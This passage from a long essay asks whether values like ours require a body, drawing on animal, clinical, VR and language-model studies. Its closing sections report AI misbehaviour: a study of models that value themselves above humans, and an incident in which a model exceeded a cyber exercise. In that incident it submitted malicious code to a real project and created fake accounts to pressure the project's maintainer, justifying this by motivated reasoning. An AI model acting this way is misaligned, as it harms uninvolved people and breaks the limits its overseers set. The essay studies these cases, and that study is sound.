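Chimpanzees raised by chimpanzees also comfort companions who have lost a fight, so Lucy's kindness is weak evidence of what a loving home can do. Her strength and destructiveness are equally weak evidence that the home failed, because an angry toddler as strong as she was would be just as hard to live with. Each case also involves a single animal, and devoted foster parents wrote most of the reports. The cases show fairly clearly that a human home can change an ape's habits and even which species it groups itself with, without giving it human development in general. They can't be used to separate the effect of an ape's drives from that of its brain or its throat, which is badly suited to speech.

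### Puppies and wolf pups

Wolf pups and dog puppies make a better comparison than chimpanzees and children, because their bodies are much more alike. In 2021 Hannah Salomons and colleagues tested 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf pups aged 5 to 18 weeks. To give the wolves the advantage, people fed the wolf pups by hand and slept beside them from the first weeks of life, while the puppies lived mostly with their mothers and littermates.

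In one test, a person hid a treat in one of two bowls and pointed to the right one, or put a small block beside it. Of 31 dog puppies, 17 followed these hints reliably, compared with none of 26 wolf pups. The puppies were also about 30 times as likely to approach a stranger. The two groups did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control, so slower development in the wolves does not explain the difference.

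Cruz's example of the dog left open how a wolf-like animal would turn out if it lived with people but was not bred by them. These pups give part of an answer, though only for the first few months of life, when living with people did not make up for thousands of years of selection. Wanting to approach people is closer to a value than following a pointing finger, which is a skill.

Upbringing still had an effect in a 2022 study by Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues, who raised ten wolves and twelve dogs in the same way and tested them at 23 weeks. The wolves, like the dogs, sought more contact with the person who had raised them than with a stranger, and that person's return calmed them when they were pacing. A wolf can evidently become attached to a particular person without being friendly to people in general. This kind of attachment would be reasonable in a guard robot but inadequate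 in a robot that should help any visitor who falls.

A Soviet experiment came closer to isolating the effect of selection. From 1959, Dmitry Belyaev bred farmed foxes only for tameness, and his team did not train the cubs. By the tenth generation, 18% of the foxes sought human attention, whining and licking the researchers' hands, and by the twentieth, 35% did. Selection later gave some foxes floppy ears and different coats, but researchers don't think these physical changes made them friendly.

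Selection can also make an animal friendlier in some ways but not in others. Mouginot and colleagues mention that dogs join forces less than wolves do to fight other groups, but have not become less aggressive in every way within their own group.

### Helping in very different bodies

Rats have very different bodies from ours, but they sometimes help each other. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with a cagemate trapped in a narrow tube. Only the free rat could open the tube, by tipping its door, and nobody trained it to. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions, such as an empty tube or one holding a toy rat. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the rats usually opened both tubes and left some of the chocolate for the other rat.

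Rats that free a trapped rat may want company more than they want to help. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats kept opening the door even when the trapped rat escaped into a separate space. In 2014 Alan Silberberg and colleagues objected that those rats had learned to open the door while doing so still brought them a companion. When the trapped rat escaped into a separate space from the start, most free rats failed to learn to open the door.

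Whatever the motive, helping depended on which rats the helper had lived with. In a second study, also in 2014, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that white rats freed strangers of their own strain but not black-and-white rats of another strain, unless they had lived with one. The researchers then moved newborn white rats into black-and-white litters. As adults, these rats freed black-and-white strangers but not white ones, so having a white body was not enough to make them help other white rats. In the notation of the ideal test, this experiment changed *D* and kept *B* and *R* the same. It is good evidence that experience can determine who benefits from an inherited tendency to help.

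The same group tested whether helping depends on the helper's own distress. Rats given midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, opened the door less often for a trapped rat but still opened it for chocolate. This fits the idea, in Asada's and Byrnes's accounts, that an animal helps partly because another's trouble makes it feel bad. Nadolol, a drug that dampens stress responses such as a racing heart without acting on the brain, made no difference. The part of the distress that leads to helping therefore seems to be in the brain, so an artificial agent might be able to have something similar without a heart or adrenal glands.

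Elephants have also learned to work together in experiments. In Thailand, Joshua Plotnik and colleagues gave pairs of elephants a table of food that moved only if both pulled, each on one end of the same rope. The elephants learned to wait up to 45 seconds for a partner to arrive before pulling. One young female instead stood on her end of the rope and let her partner do the pulling. In later observations, Plotnik and Frans de Waal saw elephants touch distressed companions with their trunks and make soft chirping sounds.

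Dolphins can't hold one another, but they can help a weak companion breathe. In 2008 researchers off South Korea watched five long-beaked common dolphins form a raft under a dying one to keep it at the surface. Male bottlenose dolphins also cooperate to herd females and stop them leaving, so a body with flippers evidently allows coercion as well as rescue.

Elephants and dolphins are mammals, so both probably inherited much of the brain circuitry for looking after young. Crows and their relatives last shared an ancestor with mammals over 300 million years ago. In 2020 Lisa Horn and colleagues tested whether birds from eight species in the crow family would land on a perch that delivered food to the rest of their group but not to themselves. Although all eight species have similar bodies and needs, those in which adults help to raise other birds' chicks were more generous on average.

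Parental care may therefore matter more to helping than body shape does. The evidence is only a correlation, and elephants, dolphins and crows also have large brains and live in groups, which might also explain why they help. The correlation does fit Churchland's view that concern for others grew out of concern for the young.

### The octopus and a shared core of values

Octopuses are intelligent animals, but they are very different from humans. An octopus has three hearts and no bones, and most of its roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago. Octopuses can open jars, find their way through mazes and recognise individual keepers. Adults of most species live alone and meet mainly to mate, and they sometimes eat each other.

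Octopuses nevertheless seem to dislike pain much as we do. In a 2021 study, Robyn Crook injected octopuses with a small amount of acetic acid. The animals groomed the spot and afterwards avoided the chamber where it had happened, although they had preferred it before. A local anaesthetic stopped the grooming, and the injured octopuses came to prefer a chamber where they had received it. Octopuses can apparently learn to avoid things connected with injury and to seek relief, even though their bodies are very different from ours.

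Voles, chimpanzees, wolves, rats and octopuses treat others very differently, but nearly all of them want food and safety and avoid pain. Supporters of embodiment can reasonably reply that vulnerable bodies may produce a shared core of self-regarding values, while regard for others requires something more. If so, the comparisons between species count against the claim that a body is enough to produce all human-like values, but leave open whether it is enough to produce some of them.

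The reply is probably right about which values animals share, but it is less clear that bodies are the reason. Drexler's point about ancestry applies here too. Any animal with a vulnerable body and no interest in food would have left no descendants to study, so comparing animals can't show whether a body would produce these values in a machine. It shows only that selection reliably gives animals the drives their bodies need, as long as those drives help them reproduce.

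A mother octopus stops wanting food once eating no longer helps her reproduce. She guards her eggs, eats little or nothing and usually dies around the time they hatch. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky removed two small glands near the eyes of brooding octopuses. The octopuses left their eggs, started eating again and lived considerably longer. They had needed food just as much before the operation, but an inherited signal had turned off their desire to eat.

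The values in this shared core can also be human-like without being compatible with human interests. A person and a crocodile both want food and safety, which makes the crocodile's behaviour easier to predict, but it is still dangerous to people. Two agents that care only about themselves and need the same things, such as the only working socket in a kitchen, have more to fight over than agents whose needs don't overlap.

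## People with unusual bodies and experiments that alter bodily experience

Comparing people whose bodily experience differs isolates the body's contribution better than comparing species does, because nearly all people inherit similar drives and grow up among other people. Some people have never felt pain, some have never smiled, and some have lost the use of a hand after a stroke. Experimenters can also change how a volunteer's body feels for a few minutes.

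### People who have never felt pain

In congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, the nerve fibres that carry pain signals don't work properly. The condition removes both a sensor and an innate penalty that teaches children what to avoid, so in the notation of the ideal test it changes both *B* and *R*. If people share another's pain by recalling their own, as Asada proposes for robots, those who have never felt pain should find it hard to feel for someone who is hurt.

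Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested 12 people with congenital insensitivity to pain. The patients read descriptions of events, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated from 1 to 10 how much each would hurt somebody else. Their ratings were much like those of a control group, and they recognised pain in faces about as readily. But when they watched videos of accidents in which nobody's face or cries showed pain, they rated the injuries as less painful than the controls did and found them less upsetting. The clips included a boxer badly straining an ankle and a gymnast falling from a bar, according to *Misery and Empathy* (neurocritic, 2006), a blog post on the study.

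Most people can probably use their own memories of pain to estimate how much an injury hurts. The patients had no such memories and had to rely on something else, and some estimated better than others. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, but the controls showed no such link. As a group, the patients' empathy scores were no lower than normal. A robot that couldn't feel pain might similarly underestimate the pain of a broken hip if the injured person lay quietly. Its designers could reduce that problem by giving it a list of injuries and how much they hurt, which is roughly what the patients seem to have learned from other people.

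In a second study, Danziger's group scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 controls while they watched injuries and pained faces. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that two regions associated with pain, the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, became active in both groups. Many researchers had taken this activity to mean that observers were using their own pain circuits, but the patients had no experience of pain. The same regions respond to grief and social exclusion, so the patients may have drawn on those experiences instead. In the controls, but not in the patients, stronger activity in these regions went with stronger physical arousal.

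Temporarily reducing pain has a different effect. Association for Psychological Science's *‘I Feel Your Pain’* describes experiments by Claus Lamm in which people took a placebo that they believed was a painkiller. They reported less pain from an electric shock, and also less pain in another person they watched receive one. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (2017) reports a related effect of hypnosis. These results suggest that most people use their own pain system to judge another's pain. People born unable to feel pain may have learned over many years to judge it in other ways, which people given a placebo have had no time to do.

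More pain doesn't seem to make people more caring. In *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025), people with spinal cord injuries scored lower than healthy controls on empathic concern, and chronic pain was associated with a weaker inclination to respond prosocially. A spinal injury changes so much in a person's life that the cause of these differences is uncertain, but the result doesn't fit the idea that concern for others grows with one's own vulnerability.

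### Faces that cannot move

Moebius syndrome paralyses the face from birth, usually on both sides. According to one theory, we read an expression by faintly imitating it and noticing how that feels. If so, people with the syndrome should be bad at reading faces.

Several studies found that people with Moebius syndrome, who are born with facial paralysis, aren't worse at recognizing facial expressions. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which 37 people with the syndrome named emotions in photographs about as accurately as 37 controls. Critics thought the task might have been too easy to reveal a small deficit. Vannuscorps and colleagues therefore gave 11 people with the syndrome five harder tasks, including naming an expression shown for 150 milliseconds, judging a state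 of mind from the eyes alone and telling real smiles from fake ones.

Two of the 11 participants with Moebius syndrome did as well as highly educated young controls on all five expression-recognition tasks. One of the two had some of the most severe facial paralysis in the group. The other nine fell short on at least one task, but seven of them did equally badly or worse at recognising faces or hearing emotion in speech. Moebius syndrome often affects eyesight and eye movements, so paralysis may not have caused their difficulties. The two successes refute the claim that nobody can read expressions well without imitating them, but they don't show that imitation never helps.

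Other studies have found mild deficits. De Stefani and Sessa (2023), in *Sensitivity to Basic Emotional Expressions and the Emotion Perception Space*, compared 11 adults with Moebius syndrome to 33 controls and found a small remaining deficit in processing emotion. In *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation*, 13 nine-year-olds with the syndrome were slightly worse than other children at recognising emotions, and their bodies reacted less to the faces.

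The most detailed study so far may explain why the results vary. Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues (2026), in *Facial palsy reveals the sensorimotor contribution to facial-emotion recognition*, tested 15 people with Moebius syndrome and 19 whose faces became paralysed later in life. A physiotherapist scored how much facial movement each person had left. On average, neither group was worse than its controls at recognising expressions, but within each group, people who could move their faces more were better at reading ambiguous ones, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.60. For clear expressions, the correlation was 0.62 in the Moebius group and 0.41, which was not statistically significant, in the other group. They conclude that moving one's face early in life helps one learn what clear expressions look like, and that adults rely on their own facial movements when an expression is hard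 to read.

The size of the effect is doubtful. Their model predicts that someone with the syndrome and a movement score of 20 will identify 40% of ambiguous expressions, and someone with a score of 80 will identify 69%. Extending the same line to a score of 100, which means a normal face, gives

$$40 + \frac{69 - 40}{80 - 20} \times (100 - 20) \approx 79\%$$

But 117 adults without paralysis averaged only 55% on these expressions. Either the benefit of movement levels off well before the face can move normally, or the small sample of 15 made the benefit look larger than it is.

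People born without hands show a similar pattern. Vannuscorps and colleagues cite studies in which such people recognised hand actions as quickly and accurately as anyone else. Sessa and colleagues cite a later study in which they did worse when the film showed only points of light on the moving body. Having the relevant body part seems to help mainly when there is little visual information.

All of this evidence concerns whether people know what others feel. None of the face-reading tasks measured whether participants would help, and someone who misreads a frown may still care a great deal about the person frowning.

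### Psychopathy

Psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by callousness, manipulation and antisocial behaviour, is close to the reverse case because it occurs in people whose bodies appear ordinary. Crable reports a comparison between unfeeling machines and sociopaths, which relies on the idea that sociopaths know how others feel without being moved by it.

The evidence only partly supports this idea. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (2025), a meta-analysis of 11 studies, found a correlation of −0.35 between psychopathy and affective empathy, or sharing another's feelings. This is a moderate association, in which psychopathy accounts for about 12% of the variation in affective empathy (0.35 squared). *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026) used a performance test as well as questionnaires. On the test, psychopathic traits again had a correlation of −0.35 with affective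 empathy, but only −0.04 with cognitive empathy, the ability to identify what someone feels.

Questionnaire results are less clear-cut. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (2024) cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, with slightly larger deficits in affective empathy. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (2026), men with high psychopathy scored lower on both concern for others and taking others' perspectives. After the researchers adjusted each score for the other, only the difference in concern remained.

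A supporter of embodiment might answer that these people's bodies are unusual in less visible ways, such as how strongly their hearts react to a threat. The supporter might add that some of them may have had violent or neglectful childhoods. Both answers could be right, but both imply that being able to get hurt is not enough to produce concern for others.

### What a human brain can make up for

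People who have never felt pain have ordinary empathy scores, but this doesn't show whether a machine would need pain to care about injured people. Suppose that an agent comes to care about them if it has either inherited social instincts or its own memories of pain. People who can't feel pain would still care because they have the instincts, but a machine without those instincts would need the memories.

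The patients also lack only one kind of bodily experience. They have felt hunger, cold, tiredness, fear and probably grief, and their parents and friends have told them all their lives what hurts. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* (2024) describes a similar result in people born without a limb, who feel distress when they see that limb injured in someone else. These people have other limbs that can be hurt, and they inherited brains that evolved in bodies with four limbs.

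Positive results in people may overstate how much a body would help a robot. If moving their own faces helps people read ambiguous expressions, that may be because the human brain closely links seeing faces to moving them. In that case, a robot with a flexible face would not benefit unless its designers built a similar link or its training produced one.

Nobody has ever grown up without any bodily needs, so no study of unusual bodies, however large, could include the case that matters most for software. Such studies can test whether a particular bodily experience is necessary for someone who has nearly everything else a human has. Fairly good evidence on this narrower question suggests that pain and facial expression are useful sources of information that people can partly replace.

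### The hand one uses and the side one prefers

Bodies influence evaluations in at least one well-tested way. In 2009 the psychologist Daniel Casasanto told people about a character called Bob who loved one animal and hated another. He asked them to draw the animal Bob loved in the box to Bob's left or the box to his right, whichever seemed better for good things. Right-handers tended to choose the right box and left-handers the left. Casasanto proposed that people act more smoothly on their dominant side and come to associate that ease with goodness.

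Yamada, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Where the ‘bad’ and the ‘good’ go*, repeated the experiment with 2,222 people in 12 countries. The good animal went on the right for 1,258 right-handers and on the left for 810. Among left-handers, 64 put it on the right and 90 on the left. The ratio of the odds is

$$\frac{1258/810}{64/90} \approx 2.18$$

so the odds of putting the good animal on the right were about twice as high for right-handers. In both groups, roughly 60% favoured their dominant side, where chance would give 50%.

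The left-handers make this good evidence for an effect of the body. Many cultures associate the right with good, as in "my right-hand man", so culture alone should lead left-handers to favour the right too. The association varied a lot between countries in Yamada and colleagues' data, although they suggest that culture doesn't determine it. Among right-handers, 77% in India put the good animal on the right, compared with 44% in Iran. The direction of writing doesn't obviously explain this, since Hebrew is written from right to left, like Persian, and the figure in Israel was 65%.

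The preference can affect more serious choices. *Specific to Whose Body?* reports experiments in which people chose between two products or two job applicants based on side-by-side descriptions. They again tended to favour the one on their dominant side. Children show a similar bias by the age of five.

In 2011 Casasanto and Evangelia Chrysikou found that right-handers' association of good with the right can reverse. They studied people who had been right-handed before a stroke. Those who had lost the use of their left hand still linked good with the right, but those who had lost the use of their right hand linked it with the left. Healthy right-handers also linked good with the left after doing a fiddly task for a few minutes with a bulky glove on their right hand. The glove experiment is particularly useful because the researchers chose which hand each person wore the glove on, so it supports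 a causal effect of using the body.

The effect also seems shallow, since wearing a glove can reverse the preference within minutes. The preference is more like a record of what has been easy lately than a stable value, and it probably has most influence when people have little other information. A robot with a stiff left arm might come to prefer things on its right, but this would not make it treat people on that side more kindly or more cruelly.

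### Disgust, clean hands and smiles

Other experiments tried to change moral judgements by changing how the body feels. In the 2000s, researchers reported that people judged wrongdoing more harshly in a dirty room, or when hypnosis made them feel disgusted. If these effects were large, a machine without disgust might judge very differently from us. Cruz suggests this when he imagines that people would find such a machine "off".

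The effect of disgust on moral judgement now looks tiny at best. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin's 2015 meta-analysis put the average at 0.11 standard deviations, and at −0.01 after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness* cites the finding in their analysis most favourable to the theory, that disgusting tastes and smells did make people's judgements harsher.

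Even a real effect might not be specific to disgust. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), people judged offences while keeping one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those in the ice water group judged most harshly. In a second experiment, imitation vomit made people recommend heavier punishments for offences against purity than for other offences, so disgust may have a narrower effect on judgements about purity.

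A finding about cleanliness and moral judgment also failed to replicate. In 2008 Simone Schnall and colleagues showed 43 people a disgusting film and found that those who washed their hands afterward judged wrongdoing less severely than those who didn't, by 0.85 standard deviations. When David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated the experiment with 126 people in 2014, the difference was 0.01 standard deviations.

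Research on smiling went through a similar crisis, but some evidence remained. In a famous 1988 experiment, people who held a pen between their teeth, which forces a kind of smile, found cartoons funnier than people who held it between their lips. *Kinds of Replication* describes how 17 laboratories repeated this with 1,894 people and found a difference of only 0.03 in the average rating.

Supporters and critics of the theory then designed a test together. Coles, March and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*, recruited 3,878 people in 19 countries and asked them to rate their happiness after posing a happy or a neutral face. The main analysis used the 1,504 who passed all the checks, including one confirming that they had no idea what the study was about.

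| Way of posing | Extra happiness, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|
| Copying a photograph of a smiling actor | 8.2% |
| Moving particular facial muscles as instructed | 6.7% |
| Holding a pen in the mouth | 0.7% (not significant) |

Posing a smile raised happiness by an average of about 5% of the scale across the three methods, about as much as looking at pleasant pictures did. The pen may simply produce a poor smile. *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* (2026) did find that the pen affected how positively people rated happy faces, but not how they rated neutral or angry ones.

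Facial movement therefore probably has a small effect on how people feel at that moment. Coles and colleagues didn't test whether it changes what people care about, and a slightly happier person usually wants much the same things as before. The result also wouldn't apply directly to machines. A robot could curl its lips with a motor, but it wouldn't feel or do anything differently unless something inside it responded to the movement.

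### Living in another body for a few minutes

Virtual reality can alter bodily experience more dramatically. A person wearing a headset looks down and sees a virtual body that moves exactly as they do, and most people soon feel as if it were their own. The virtual body can differ from the real one in age, size or skin colour.

In 2013 Tabitha Peck and colleagues gave White participants a Black virtual body for 12 minutes. Afterwards the participants showed less implicit bias, measured by how quickly they paired Black and White faces with good and bad words. *The Effect of VR Avatar Embodiment on Improving Attitudes and Closeness* reports that their bias fell more than that of people who got a White body or saw a Black body that wasn't theirs, so seeing a Black person was not enough to explain the drop. A later experiment found that the reduction could last at least a week.

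Giving people a different virtual body can make them more biased. Banakou, Beacco and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual body ownership and its consequences for implicit racial bias*, gave 92 White women either a White or a Black body and put them on a virtual street corner for three minutes. The crowd was friendly, neutral or hostile. In the hostile crowd, where passers-by glared and walked away, the women in Black bodies showed more implicit bias than those in White ones. An earlier study set in a job interview also found an increase. Banakou and colleagues think that an unpleasant experience stops people from forming new positive associations with the body they are in.

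In *Behavioral and neurophysiological indices of the racial bias modulation after virtual embodiment* (2023), bias fell again in a neutral setting, which supports this account. But pleasant or neutral settings don't always reduce bias. *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction* (2022), a systematic review, includes an experiment in which men given a woman scientist's virtual body were no less biased about women in science than men given a man's.

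The crowd's hostility fits the idea from developmental robotics that a body affects its owner partly through how others treat it. If so, giving a robot a human-looking body could make its values better or worse, depending on how people treated it.

These experiments also fall far short of measuring values. The effect lasted a week, probably longer than that of a posed smile, but it was a change in scores on a reaction-time test. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies of attempts to change implicit biases. They found that the changes were usually small, and that changes in test scores did not explain changes in behaviour. Someone who has spent 12 minutes in a Black virtual body may therefore score lower on the test for a week and still treat Black people as before.

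## Language models without bodies, and robots run by language models

Even people with the most unusual bodies have felt hungry, cold and tired. A language model has no bodily needs, so it provides the best available test of whether an agent must have a body to have values like ours. The results are hard to interpret because models learn from text written by people with bodies, and because a model's stated moral judgments are much easier to find out than how it will act.

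### How closely models judge as people do

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. The correlation may be this high partly because the scenarios vary widely in severity, since almost anyone would rate a murder as worse than a white lie.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models with people on 500 items chosen to require some moral thought, such as whether an excuse for neglecting a duty is reasonable. Three people judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each agreed with the majority on 88% or 89% of the items, and two people judging the same item agreed with each other 88% of the time.

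This comparison slightly flatters the models, because a majority verdict is easier to match than one person's. If *u* is the share of items on which all three people agreed, the share on which two of them agree is

$$u + \frac{1-u}{3} = 0.881$$

so *u* is about 0.82. A typical person therefore sided with the majority on 0.82 + 0.18 × 2/3, or 94%, of the items, though that person's own vote helped to form the majority. The models were a little less typical than the people, but not by much.

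Machidon and colleagues stress that models often give different reasons from people even when they reach the same verdict. For actions that someone judged wrong, they measured the overlap between two lists of moral principles as the number on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap averaged 0.35 between a person and a model and 0.42 between two people, so people's reasons differed from the models' only slightly more than from each other's. The models in this comparison included some weaker open ones. Between leading models, the overlap was much higher, at 0.69.

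Language models' moral judgments match people's less well when people disagree. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, with an average of 32 human verdicts on each, and asked ten models for the same number of verdicts. Where people nearly all agreed, so did the models. Where people were about evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by an average of 34 percentage points, and even the best models often kept giving the same answer. The models' explanations also relied on fewer values. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy, made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common.

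But a single person asked the same question 32 times would also give the same answer each time, and would probably appeal to the same few values. These results suggest that a model is more like one fairly conventional person than a crowd. That is still human-like, although the lack of variety could matter a great deal if millions of people ask the same model for advice.

It isn't clear whether models become more human-like as they grow. The Moral Machine is a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Across 75 model configurations, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the distance *D* from human preferences falls with the number of parameters *S* roughly as

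$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model ten times as large is therefore about 21% closer to human preferences, and a model must be a thousand times as large to halve the distance. However, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) used 116 short moral vignettes and found that each developer's larger and more capable models answered less like a representative sample of Americans than its smaller ones did. Larger models may be better at predicting what people would say, while their developers' training may move their own answers away from those predictions.

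### Whether models have stable preferences

If a model's answers changed with every rewording, it would have no values to compare with ours. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by having models choose between pairs of outcomes and checking whether a single scale of utility could explain the choices. In the version of the scale they used, the probability that a model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

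$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the denominator is 1 for every pair, and a model picks A over B 84% of the time and B over C 84% of the time. A is then one unit above B, and B is one unit above C, so the model should pick A over C 98% of the time. A model whose choices were unrelated to each other would fail this kind of check.

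Mazeika and colleagues found that models' choices fit such a scale surprisingly well, and that larger models were more coherent. Some of the preferences were unwelcome, such as a model valuing itself above humans. A model could learn to express that preference without a body or a survival drive, because people have written a great deal about selfishness and about machines that want to live. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) has since applied the approach to models' preferences about education.

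Other evidence suggests that the preferences are fragile. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up. That conclusion seems too sweeping for studies that vary the labels and order of the options, since this partly cancels out such biases. The finding is still a good reason to distrust any result that depends on a single wording.

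### What models miss about bodies

Language models represent bodily experience less accurately than most other things. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The ratings covered, for example, how exciting each word was, how much people experienced the thing by smelling it, and how much they used their torso in dealing with it. A model's ratings were no less similar to a person's than another person's were in 16 of 28 comparisons for qualities such as emotion, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. Models also trained on images did better on qualities related to vision.

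These models are now old, but *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a large and consistent difference between people and 21 newer models in how they ground abstract concepts.

Language models can close much of the gap between their sensorimotor representations and people's without having a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of words. The correlation between how the model and people arranged concepts rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, so the model had learned more than the individual ratings. But training on the same kind of information in a question-and-answer format helped much less, which suggests that the model acquired a fairly specific skill.

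A gap in concepts might affect values indirectly. Suppose a robot takes a child's sweets and its owner scolds it. Whether it also learns not to take the child's toys depends on which actions it treats as similar. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this with simple learners that repeatedly chose among described actions and got rewards based on human moral ratings. The learners judged similarity using different language models. Those whose judgments were closer to people's took fewer harmful actions while learning and did better with actions they hadn't met before.

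If a body made a robot's concepts more human-like, it could plausibly help the robot learn our values with fewer accidents. However, Wynn and colleagues call human-like concepts helpful but not sufficient. People's ratings still determined what the learners pursued.

### Internal states as a safety measure

Kadambi and colleagues think models lack internal embodiment, the monitoring and regulation of a system's own states, and that this is more important than knowledge about bodies. They argue in the journal *Neuron* that internal embodiment would make AI safer, according to McNulty (2026) in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*.

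Their main demonstration concerns perception. They showed models a picture of about a dozen dots placed at the joints of a human figure, and Gemini 2.0 called it a constellation. Some other models recognised the person, but every model they tested failed when they rotated the picture by 20 degrees.

UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* attributes people's success at this task to a lifetime of bodily experience, but also notes that newborns, who have had very little such experience, can do it. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues found that newly hatched chicks, which had never seen anything move, preferred dots that moved like a hen, or even a cat, to dots that moved at random. An inherited detector seems a better explanation than experience, at least for the youngest. Later Gemini models also improved at recognising the upright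 figure without acquiring a body.

Marco Iacoboni, one of the senior researchers, told UCLA Health that an AI system without internal costs "has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors". The researchers suggest giving models lasting signals of uncertainty, confidence and processing load. A model that tracked its own uncertainty might well make fewer confident mistakes. But a program in a data centre could have all of these signals, so this safety argument supports self-monitoring more than it supports having a body.

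Kadambi and colleagues cite homeostatic coupling to connect internal states with kindness. But in Yoshida and Man's experiments, agents with internal needs let their partners starve unless the researchers made the partner's need part of the reward.

Kadambi and colleagues propose new tests but did not run them. In one, a model would have to rest or find food when its simulated energy was low, even if this conflicted with its task. In another, researchers would see whether a model shared resources with an agent in distress. A household robot could pass the first test by leaving an injured person on the floor while it recharged, so designers would need to consider the two scores together.

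### Knowing that an act is harmful

A case from Antonio Damasio's research gives supporters of embodiment a good reason to separate judging from being moved to act. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio described a man who had lost part of his frontal lobes because of a tumour. He reasoned normally about moral and social problems on paper, but his decisions about work, money and marriage were disastrous. Damasio suggested that the man no longer had the bodily feelings that deter most people from bad options. A language model might similarly identify an act as harmful but have nothing to hold it back. However, the man still had an ordinary body, so his problem was the lack of a working connection between bodily feelings and decisions.

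A recent incident shows how far a model's actions can diverge from its judgement. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it attacked an unrelated software project by submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute says the attack caused no real-world harm.

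Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation. They stopped the model just before it submitted the code, then edited the summary it used to remember its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope. It still attacked in every run, even after 16 edits.

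When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The direct order therefore affected its behavior far more than evidence that attacking would hurt somebody.

The model's justification was often that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, although a real programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the model to carry on. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, though their evidence for the cause is indirect. If they are right, Mythos 5 did have a motive, which was to complete the task.

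They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

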